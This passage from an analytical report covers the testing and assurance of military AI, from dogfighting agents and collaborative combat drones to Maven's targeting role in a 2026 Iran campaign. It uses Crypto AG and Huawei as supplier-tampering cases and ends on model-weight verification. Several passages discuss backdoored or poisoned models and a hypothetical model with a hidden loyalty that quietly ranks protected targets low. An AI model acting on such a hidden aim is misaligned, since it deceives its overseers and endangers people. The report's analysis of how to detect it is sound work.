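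Even with a complete specification, there would be too many situations to test. The simplified model in Singletary and colleagues' tests describes one aircraft with eight numbers, such as its altitude, position and roll angle, so two aircraft need 16. Testing every combination of ten values for each number would take 10^16 runs, or about 27 million years at a million simulated fights a day. Many of these combinations are equivalent or impossible, but including an opponent's choices and a camera's images would add far more combinations than could be excluded.

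With many conventional systems, testers can skip most combinations because they know how the system behaves between two tested points. If a wing holds at 5 g and at 7 g, it will hold at 6 g. Testers can rely on this less with neural networks. The National Academies' committee pointed out that most of them are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. But real inputs contain noise and gaps, and nobody has a good theory of how a network responds to them. Networks often fail in a "brittle" way, meaning a small change in the input can ruin the output.

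Distribution shift, the difference between test conditions and real ones, makes these gaps dangerous. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, restricts the flight to daylight, two aircraft in formation, preplanned scenarios and no adversary. These restrictions are sensible for a first flight, but success under them is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a night battle with twenty aircraft. The Have Remy team tried to prepare its agents for the shift from simulator to aircraft by randomly varying the simulated conditions, hoping that the real aircraft would fall within the range. The participants judged that this worked. They did not judge the agents on whether they escaped every missile, because some were impossible to escape.

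The committee also found that nobody below the Air Force's top leadership had the authority to reform AI testing, and recommended giving that authority to a general or a senior civilian. Since then, the Pentagon has issued its manual and guidebook on testing AI, and more AI agents have flown the X-62A. Testers now have better procedures and more experience, but they still lack a specification for good judgement in combat and a way to predict what retraining will change.

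### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose the Air Force wants 95 per cent confidence that an agent takes a wrong action, such as firing without a clear line of fire, in fewer than one engagement in 10,000. The sampling formula for warheads applies here. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no wrong action in *n* trials would be 0.9999^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is 29,956, so testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. To allow for one failure, they need about 47,000 trials.

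DARPA's entire campaign took 21 flights. If each flight allowed ten engagements, a number assumed here for illustration, 30,000 trials would take 3,000 flights.

The trials must also be representative, drawn from the same mix of situations the agent will meet in service. Thirty thousand engagements that all start from the same position are little more than one trial repeated. If the agent later meets a type of decoy that was missing from the trials, testers cannot use the trial results to estimate how often it will fire at one.

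Developers may retrain the agent after it passes. Shield AI did something like this during the X-62A flights. Pilots complained that the agent closed in too fast when it was about to use its gun, and they suggested a rule for slowing down as the range shortened. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the agent's next attacks were more precise and safer. But the weights that govern a gun attack may also affect how the agent defends itself, and nobody can check this by reading them. In the worst case, testers would have to repeat all 30,000 trials, because the originals tested only the old version.

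Testers can save some of the work by feeding the recorded inputs from the old trials to both versions and comparing their commands. If the commands are identical throughout, the old results still apply to those situations. Where they differ, the new version would have flown a different path, and testers cannot tell from the recording what it would have done next.

Simulation can provide enough test fights, but it measures only the failure rate in the simulator. Shield AI's agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, so 30,000 would take less than an hour, and the company could repeat them after every update. But if the simulator is badly wrong about one real situation in 100, an agent with a perfect simulated record could fail in every one of those situations. Its real failure rate would then be 1 per cent, a hundred times the limit.

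Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator by flying some of the same engagements and comparing the results. Shield AI found that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Engineers can validate the simulated motion of the aircraft most thoroughly, because the laws of aerodynamics let them extend a few measurements to many other conditions. No comparable laws describe how an enemy pilot will react or what a jammed radar will display, so a credible simulation of these needs much more real data, which engineers are unlikely to get from an enemy in peacetime.

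### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

When the National Academies' committee reported in 2023, the Air Force had bought no modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in secret ones. That changed with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The Air Force aims for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

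A CCA has no cockpit and so no safety pilot, which means more depends on its software. This has two layers: flight software, which keeps the aircraft in the air, and mission software, or the "AI pilot", which chooses manoeuvres to carry out a human operator's instructions. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so the mission software need not be a single trained network.

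On 6 April 2026 a prototype of General Atomics' YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. No one was hurt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the autopilot, part of the flight software, had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The AI pilot did not cause the crash. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

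The company's president said in Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties. But that autopilot was for slow surveillance drones, and the CCA needed a new one that could handle sharp turns. The new one had flown about 43 times. Even if none of those flights had crashed, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate was below about 7 per cent. The X-62A's safety trips had protected it partly because nobody had changed them since the 1990s. A newly written safety layer needs its own testing before anyone can rely on it to contain an AI.

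The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. It has contracts with six companies and plans to choose a main software supplier for the first CCAs by summer 2027, after two six-month competitive phases. A government-owned standard for connecting the software to the aircraft lets the Air Force move a program from one type of aircraft to the other. Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' programs during a single flight, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*.

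This arrangement makes it easier to replace a poor program, but it multiplies the testing. Six programs on two types of aircraft make 12 combinations, and each update creates a new version to test. The standard ensures that a program can read the aircraft's data and send it commands, but not that a manoeuvre that suits one aircraft also suits the other. A company would have to fly more than 160 real engagements a day to fit 30,000 into one six-month phase, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation. The Air Force has tied part of the payment to operators' feedback and performance in combat. This gives suppliers a reason to fix faults, but some faults will emerge only after the aircraft are in service.

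The flight tests have become more demanding. In April, ordinary airmen flew the YFQ-44A in place of engineers and test pilots. In October, an F-22 pilot directed one from the air, according to Singsit (2026) in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In November, several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range combat tactics, using Shield AI's software, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

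The YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in July. The test team had first flown it with dummy missiles, then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands exactly. During the firing, the software received data on a target's position and movement, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft launched the missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a human will always decide whether to release a weapon. General Atomics' aircraft later fired a missile from an internal bay, as Stassis reported in Defense News on 1 December.

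In both firings the target existed only as data. The tests could therefore show that the aircraft obeyed the operator and launched the missile properly, but not whether an operator in a real battle would have good grounds to order a launch. That depends on whether the system has correctly identified what it is tracking.

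## Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign: checking an AI that proposes targets

The Maven Smart System is software that US forces use to find targets, choose weapons and order attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that AI could search the drone video its analysts had no time to watch. The data company Palantir builds the current system. On 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets.

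### From a detection to an order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system is usually used. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, which an analyst then confirms or rejects.

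A user can then select the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Proposals go through the chain of command for approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*.

Some targets come from planners' lists of fixed sites, such as bases and headquarters, rather than from a yellow box. Planners may have entered these sites in a database years earlier, so a reviewer has to check whether each entry is still true.

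### What Claude added

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a separate software layer. The model used in the Iran campaign was Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official said they had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

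Accounts of Claude's part in choosing targets differ. The Washington Post, as summarised by Hvylya, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if other parts of Maven supply candidate targets and Claude sorts and describes them.

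The system's ranking still matters, because staff with more candidates than they can study will start at the top of the list. A model with a hidden loyalty could protect someone by ranking certain sites low or leaving them out. Reviewers would not notice, because they examine only the targets the system proposes. There is no public evidence that this happened in Iran.

### Minutes per target

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave the total as "13,000 targets in 38 days" in a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). That averages 342 a day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the 13,000 as strikes, but the two counts can differ because one target can take several strikes. It also cites a book on Project Maven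 for a much higher rate of 5,000 targets in one day.

The time a person could spend checking each target depends partly on how many people did this work, which the Pentagon has not said. The calculation here is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 reviewers worked in two twelve-hour shifts and did nothing but check targets, ten would be on duty at any time, giving 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of checking a day.

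| Targets in a day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (campaign average) | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 (first day) | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 5,000 (highest figure cited) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

If two people have to examine every target separately, each gets half the time. But planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and could have studied those for much longer. Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a box contains a missile launcher, but it is very little time to find out who has been using a building.

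CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises are good evidence that Maven saves staff, but CSIS gives no error rate from them or from the war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

Nobody could have reviewed everything the language models handled. At one point Maven's use reached about 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or about 15 billion words if four tokens make three words. Reading that much in a day would take more than 80,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours. Reviewers can check only the finished products, and sometimes the sources behind them.

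### Why a language model is harder to certify

An image classifier has one task and a fixed list of answers, so testers can run it on pictures of vehicles they have already identified and count the mistakes. By the sampling formula used for warheads, 299 correct answers in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, provided the pictures resemble those the classifier will process in service.

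A general-purpose language model needs such a test for every task, because a model that summarises intelligence reports accurately may still be poor at ranking targets. Fifty tasks at 299 trials each come to about 15,000 trials, and experts would have to grade the many that have no single right answer. The list of tasks also keeps growing. Maven has tools that let users build their own assistants and functions without writing code, so staff can give the model work that nobody had in mind when it was approved.

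In published tests, the reliability of models depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, some invented an answer up to 94 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024 and answered from memory, so the figures are a poor guide to a current model with access to the relevant documents. Models did better on *ARMOR 2025*, the exam in military rules. Neither test involved ranking targets from live intelligence, and there is no public figure for how often Claude made mistakes at that task.

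Errors in text are also harder to notice than errors in image labels. If a classifier draws a box around a bus and labels it a missile launcher, the analyst can see the bus. A language model can produce a well-written paragraph with exact coordinates that reads the same whether they are right or wrong, so the analyst has to check the sources. Kane and Chaudhry expect such confident prose to make operators defer to it too much.

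Finally, the models change often. Pentagon policy calls for new frontier models within 30 days of release. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each supplier released four models a year, testers would have 32 to evaluate annually, which would take about 480,000 trials at 15,000 per model. Testers could use other models to grade the results, as EdgeRunner's developers did, but they would then have to check the grading models too.

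One argument for replacing models quickly is that a newer one may well make fewer mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match, and that operators will learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

### Whether the reviewer is an independent check

Stanley described his aim as "the best human-machine team possible", in which people and the machine catch each other's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether they make different mistakes.

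Suppose, with invented numbers, that 260 of 13,000 proposed targets (2 per cent) are wrong. If reviewers miss one error in ten, whatever its cause, 26 wrong targets get through. Now suppose that half of the errors come from an outdated database that the reviewers also rely on. Reviewers who are just as careful would miss all 130 of those errors and a tenth of the rest, so 143 wrong targets would get through.

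People can also stop looking for mistakes because a computer has already given an answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment with 80 students, who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The gauges were always accurate and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

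Students in a laboratory have less training than intelligence officers and much less at stake. In a later experiment closer to military work, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for soldiers, those given only a short introduction to Maven could be worse at reviewing its proposals than those trained thoroughly.

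### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the death toll at 175 or more. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission later counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

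The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, although the government had not formally admitted it by late September. An official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a full investigation had begun. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers told reporters that the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

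Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show the school building inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. By 2026 the school had its own website, but US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Journalists have since reported two missed chances to correct the entry. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon has confirmed neither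 report.

The role of AI is less clear. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven did recommend the site. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who also blamed people. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because software given a false database entry can recommend the wrong building even if every model in it works as designed. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed, ranked or described the school.

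If CNN's sources are right, officials disregarded the computer's warnings, so automation bias does not explain much here. Reliance on the same outdated data explains more. Semafor points out that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. A second reviewer using the same database entry would have had no more reason to doubt it than the first.

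Staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm might have found the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but that the administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Nobody can know whether a full team would have found the school, though an internet search might have been enough.

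### The Pentagon's account and its critics

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from universities, think tanks and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon. In other statements, Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike. Stanley said his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people supply the context and legal judgement the software lacks.

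The witnesses did not dispute that a person approves each strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time to stop it, and said that person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. The Minab strike supports her point about information, whatever part AI played in it.

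The critics have less evidence that AI makes targeting worse overall. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, studied early uses of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. That undercuts the Pentagon's hope that AI will save lives, but harm can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that governments should have to prove that their use of such tools is lawful.

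Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases.

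More warnings will not help if officials can bypass them as CNN's sources described. Ordinary code could block a strike order until a named officer had resolved every open alert, though this would delay some urgent attacks. Central Command could also test its reviewers by planting false entries among the proposed targets in an exercise, including former barracks that are now schools, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

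## Crypto AG and Huawei: products suspected of serving another government

There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with Maven. But suppliers do sometimes tamper with what they sell to governments and armed groups, including products without AI. Thousands of pagers that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had bought worked normally until September 2024, when they exploded because Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the batteries.

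Two cases show what a careful buyer can find out about whether a product serves another government. For about half a century, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines that American and German codebreakers had deliberately weakened. Britain later feared that Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, might similarly weaken its products for the Chinese government, and had a team of experts read Huawei's code.

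### A cipher company with secret owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made a fortune from a cipher machine that American troops carried in the Second World War. He opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) tells the company's story from a classified CIA history and a parallel German one. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto in 1970. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA continued alone until 2018.

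Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries. It made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article. The American and German partners argued about which governments counted as friendly. The Americans shocked the Germans by wanting to read the messages of NATO allies such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

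According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest technical account, the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read 96 per cent of the messages it intercepted in 1980 from the electronic machines that the two governments had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival outside their control, the figure was about 7 per cent.

### How to weaken a cipher

An electronic cipher machine turns a message into bits (ones and zeros) and adds a stream of key bits to it, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the result is 1101. The receiver's machine has the same settings, so it produces the same key and adds it again to get back 1011. The key has to look random to everyone else.

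Crypto's machines produced the stream with shift registers, which are rows of cells that hold one bit each. At every step the bits move one place to the left, and the bit that drops out becomes the next key bit. The circuit fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the bits at certain positions. A well-designed register of 40 cells takes about 1.1 trillion steps to repeat, so a buyer who tested a million key bits would find about as many ones as zeros and no repetition.

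A codebreaker who knew the wiring could still break this register by correctly guessing how a message begins. Suppose it begins with MINISTER. The eight letters make 40 bits in the five-bit code that teleprinters used. Subtracting them from the intercepted text leaves 40 key bits, which are what the register's 40 cells held at the start. The codebreaker can then run a copy of the register and read the rest of the message.

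Crypto's machines combined registers in more complicated ways and were harder to break. The principle came from Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, who saw that a circuit could appear to produce endless random characters but repeat often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Unlike a backdoor in an AI model, the weakness needed no trigger. It was present in every message from every copy of the machine, so any buyer with enough skill could have found it at any time.

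### Why owning the machine was not enough

Rigged machines passed the obvious test, which is to encipher a message on one machine and decipher it on another. They also kept out eavesdroppers who lacked the skill or computing power to exploit the weakness. Comparing several machines of the same version would not have revealed the weakness either, since all of them had the same algorithm.

Around 1980 the owners also agreed that a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that any flaw someone found had to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors", according to the German history quoted in the Daily Herald. They hired Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to design such algorithms and reassure customers who doubted the algorithms. Before the purchase, the CIA and NSA had agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers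 would learn different ideas of secure operation.

Buyers who distrusted Crypto had few safe alternatives. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western intelligence had some control over, and describes smear campaigns against Gretag, which refused to cooperate. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian company that the BND controlled at the time, though it is unclear how much of that company's equipment was weak.

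Some of Crypto's own engineers had access to the designs and found the flaws, though they knew nothing about the owners. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli discovered that he could break the company's main product line, the HC-500 series, if he knew 100 characters of a message. His colleague Mengia Caflisch designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared being unable to break it. Managers noticed after 50 machines had been built with it. They sold those machines to banks and put the rigged algorithm back into the rest.

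### The buyers who became suspicious

Several governments found evidence of their own:

| Buyer | Evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and Egypt, by 1976 | They found the weakness in an early electronic machine, the H-460 | Crypto gave each customer a new algorithm, which the NSA could still read |
| Syria, by 1976 | It found that its army's voice encryptor was weak | Crypto's research chief, Peter Frutiger, fixed it properly, and the NSA lost the traffic |
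| Yugoslavia, 1978 | It showed visiting Crypto staff how to break a machine | Crypto's engineers supplied their own fix before the NSA could supply a weaker one |
| Argentina, 1979 | Its navy found the flaw in the HC-500 series | It accepted a replacement designed by the NSA |
| Argentina, 1982 | It learned after the Falklands War that its codes had failed | Widman blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying |
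| Iran, from 1986 | President Reagan revealed that the US had read messages from Libya, another Crypto customer | Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, but soon resumed buying |

The evidence from the 1970s was good evidence that the machines were weak, but it could not show whether someone had weakened them on purpose. Most of these buyers treated the flaw as a mistake and let Crypto AG itself repair it. The Argentine navy even wanted the company to keep quiet about the flaw, because it hoped to read its neighbours' messages. Iran had better reason to suspect disloyalty but no proof of a fault, and the salesman it arrested, Hans Bühler, knew nothing about the rigging.

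Frutiger lost his job in 1977 and took his suspicions to the Swiss police. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes the investigation. The army's signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuit did not match the user documentation, but a technical writer's carelessness could also have caused the mismatch.

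The police investigated again in 1994, after Bühler went to the press. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but could trace its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with German capital. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who the owners were since the previous autumn, but told the police it had no sign that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto. It also used its knowledge of the weak machines to read other countries' messages.

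According to GPDel, every check showed that the machines Crypto sold to the Swiss authorities were sound. The committee partly credited the government's own cryptologists, who could examine and influence the designs because the company operated in Switzerland. It also concluded that the skill of checking a cipher is inseparable from the skill of breaking one. Few of Crypto's customers had cryptologists with those skills.

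### Britain's centre for checking Huawei

Britain had the skill, and it negotiated much better access than Crypto's customers had. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the arrangement.

Huawei owned and funded the centre. The staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the clearances and helped decide which products to examine. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies.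 Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The centre's staff could read the source code of Huawei's products and test the equipment on copies of British networks. In 2019 they evaluated 42 products and four complete network installations. Their findings damaged Huawei badly, even though Huawei paid their wages.

### From source code to installed software

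Source code is text written by programmers. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. A dishonest supplier could give inspectors clean source code and install a binary compiled from different code.

Inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the installed binary, but two builds of the same code often differ. The compiler may record the date or folder names, or process files in a different order. A different version of the compiler may generate different instructions. If the two binaries differ in 20,000 places, inspectors have to work out which differences are harmless and which might be a backdoor.

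Reproducible builds solve this problem. The supplier fixes the compiler version, its settings and the order of the files, and replaces the date with a constant. Everyone who compiles the code then gets an identical binary. Inspectors compare two copies by calculating each one's hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the file does.

The NCSC wanted all Huawei products in Britain to have "repeatable builds", according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. These should have let the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) show routinely that the installed software came from the code it held. In 2019 HCSEC was still producing special reports on the problem, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress during 2020.

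A matching build does not prove that the compiler is free of tampering. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a secret password to the login program. It also copies this behaviour into any new compiler it builds, so the source code of both programs shows no sign of the change. Inspectors who used this compiler would get matching binaries that all contained the password. They can guard against this by checking with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier.

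### From sufficient to limited assurance

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board advised the government that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the board offered "only limited assurance" of this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, because the centre had found problems in Huawei's engineering.

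The next report, in March 2019, was harsher, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The centre had counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions in the software of one mobile base station. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, engineers have to find and replace every affected copy. The board repeated its verdict for 2019, saying Huawei had made little progress, and for 2020 it again saw no overall improvement in quality.

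The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further and announced that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. That conclusion does not follow, because a saboteur would make a planted bug look accidental, as Crypto's owners required for the weaknesses in its algorithms. The more accidental bugs a product has, the easier it is to hide a planted one among them. An accidental bug that lets an attacker take over a base station is also just as useful to the attacker as a deliberate one. Poor engineering was therefore enough to rule out strong assurance, even if everyone at Huawei was honest.

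In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the country's telecoms networks and limited its share of the rest. In July it banned telephone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, IT World Canada reported. The companies also had to remove the Huawei 5G equipment they already had by the end of 2027. In 2022 ministers put these requirements into legal orders.

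The immediate reason was that new American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC did not think it could vouch for the new designs. The centre's years of work applied to the old ones. The government did not say that anyone had found a backdoor. Reading code also could not show what Huawei would do if the Chinese government ordered it to send out a harmful update, and the oversight board did not address that question.

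### What would carry over to model weights

Crypto's engineers could read a circuit diagram and work out how to break the cipher, and the staff in Banbury could read Huawei's code. In both cases experts could point to the part that was wrong and say why, which nobody can yet do reliably with the weights of a large AI model.

The staffing arrangement would be the easiest part to apply to AI. A government could place cleared experts inside an AI company at the company's expense, under a board chaired by an official and with outside auditors. But Britain was worried about a foreign government. If the worry is that a model secretly serves the country's own leader, a board that reports to the leader's security adviser would not be independent of the person under suspicion. The board would need members whom the leader cannot appoint or dismiss, and it would also have to report to parliament or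 the courts.

Giving inspectors access to the product would work only in part for military AI. Inspectors could ask for the weights, the training code and the training data. With the weights, they could run as many tests as they liked and conduct an alignment audit for hidden objectives. They could read the training code as the Banbury staff read Huawei's. They could also read the data in principle, but ten trillion words would take one person about 150,000 years at 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day. They could easily miss 250 malicious documents, as many as were enough to corrupt models in the Anthropic experiment. Software can search the data much faster, but the inspectors have to know what to search for.

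Checking that the installed model is the one the inspectors tested would be easier than it was with Huawei. Nobody has to compile the weights, so the inspectors only have to compare the hashes of two files. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the buyer also needs proof of which file those computers are using.

It is much harder to show that the weights came from the training data and code that the inspectors saw. The equivalent of a reproducible build is to repeat the training and get the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In a standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and over a long training run the differences can grow until the repeated run produces a model that behaves differently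 from the original. Engineers can fix the order, though this slows training somewhat, but the check still requires a second training run, which can cost many millions of dollars for a leading model.

A method that takes less work is to save the weights at regular intervals and let inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 50. If the developer secretly changed the data in 100 stretches, the inspectors would almost certainly notice, because the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9^50, or half a per cent. If the developer changed the data in only one, the inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

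Even repeating the training completely and exactly would show only that the developer had told the truth about how it trained the model. Once the Banbury staff had matched a binary to its source code, they could read the code to learn what the binary did, but a model's training data and code do not describe its behaviour in this way. If the disclosed data contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had noticed, the inspectors would get the same poisoned model, and the hashes would match.

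## Experiments in finding a hidden aim inside an AI model

Inspectors who have a model's weights, training code and training data still have to work out whether the model has a hidden aim. Researchers measure how well these checks, called alignment audits, work by having one team give a model a hidden aim and a second team, which does not know the aim, try to find it. The first team knows the aim, so it can check the auditors' answer. Nobody can check an audit of a model on sale this way, since the model may have no hidden aim.

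### Anthropic's auditing game

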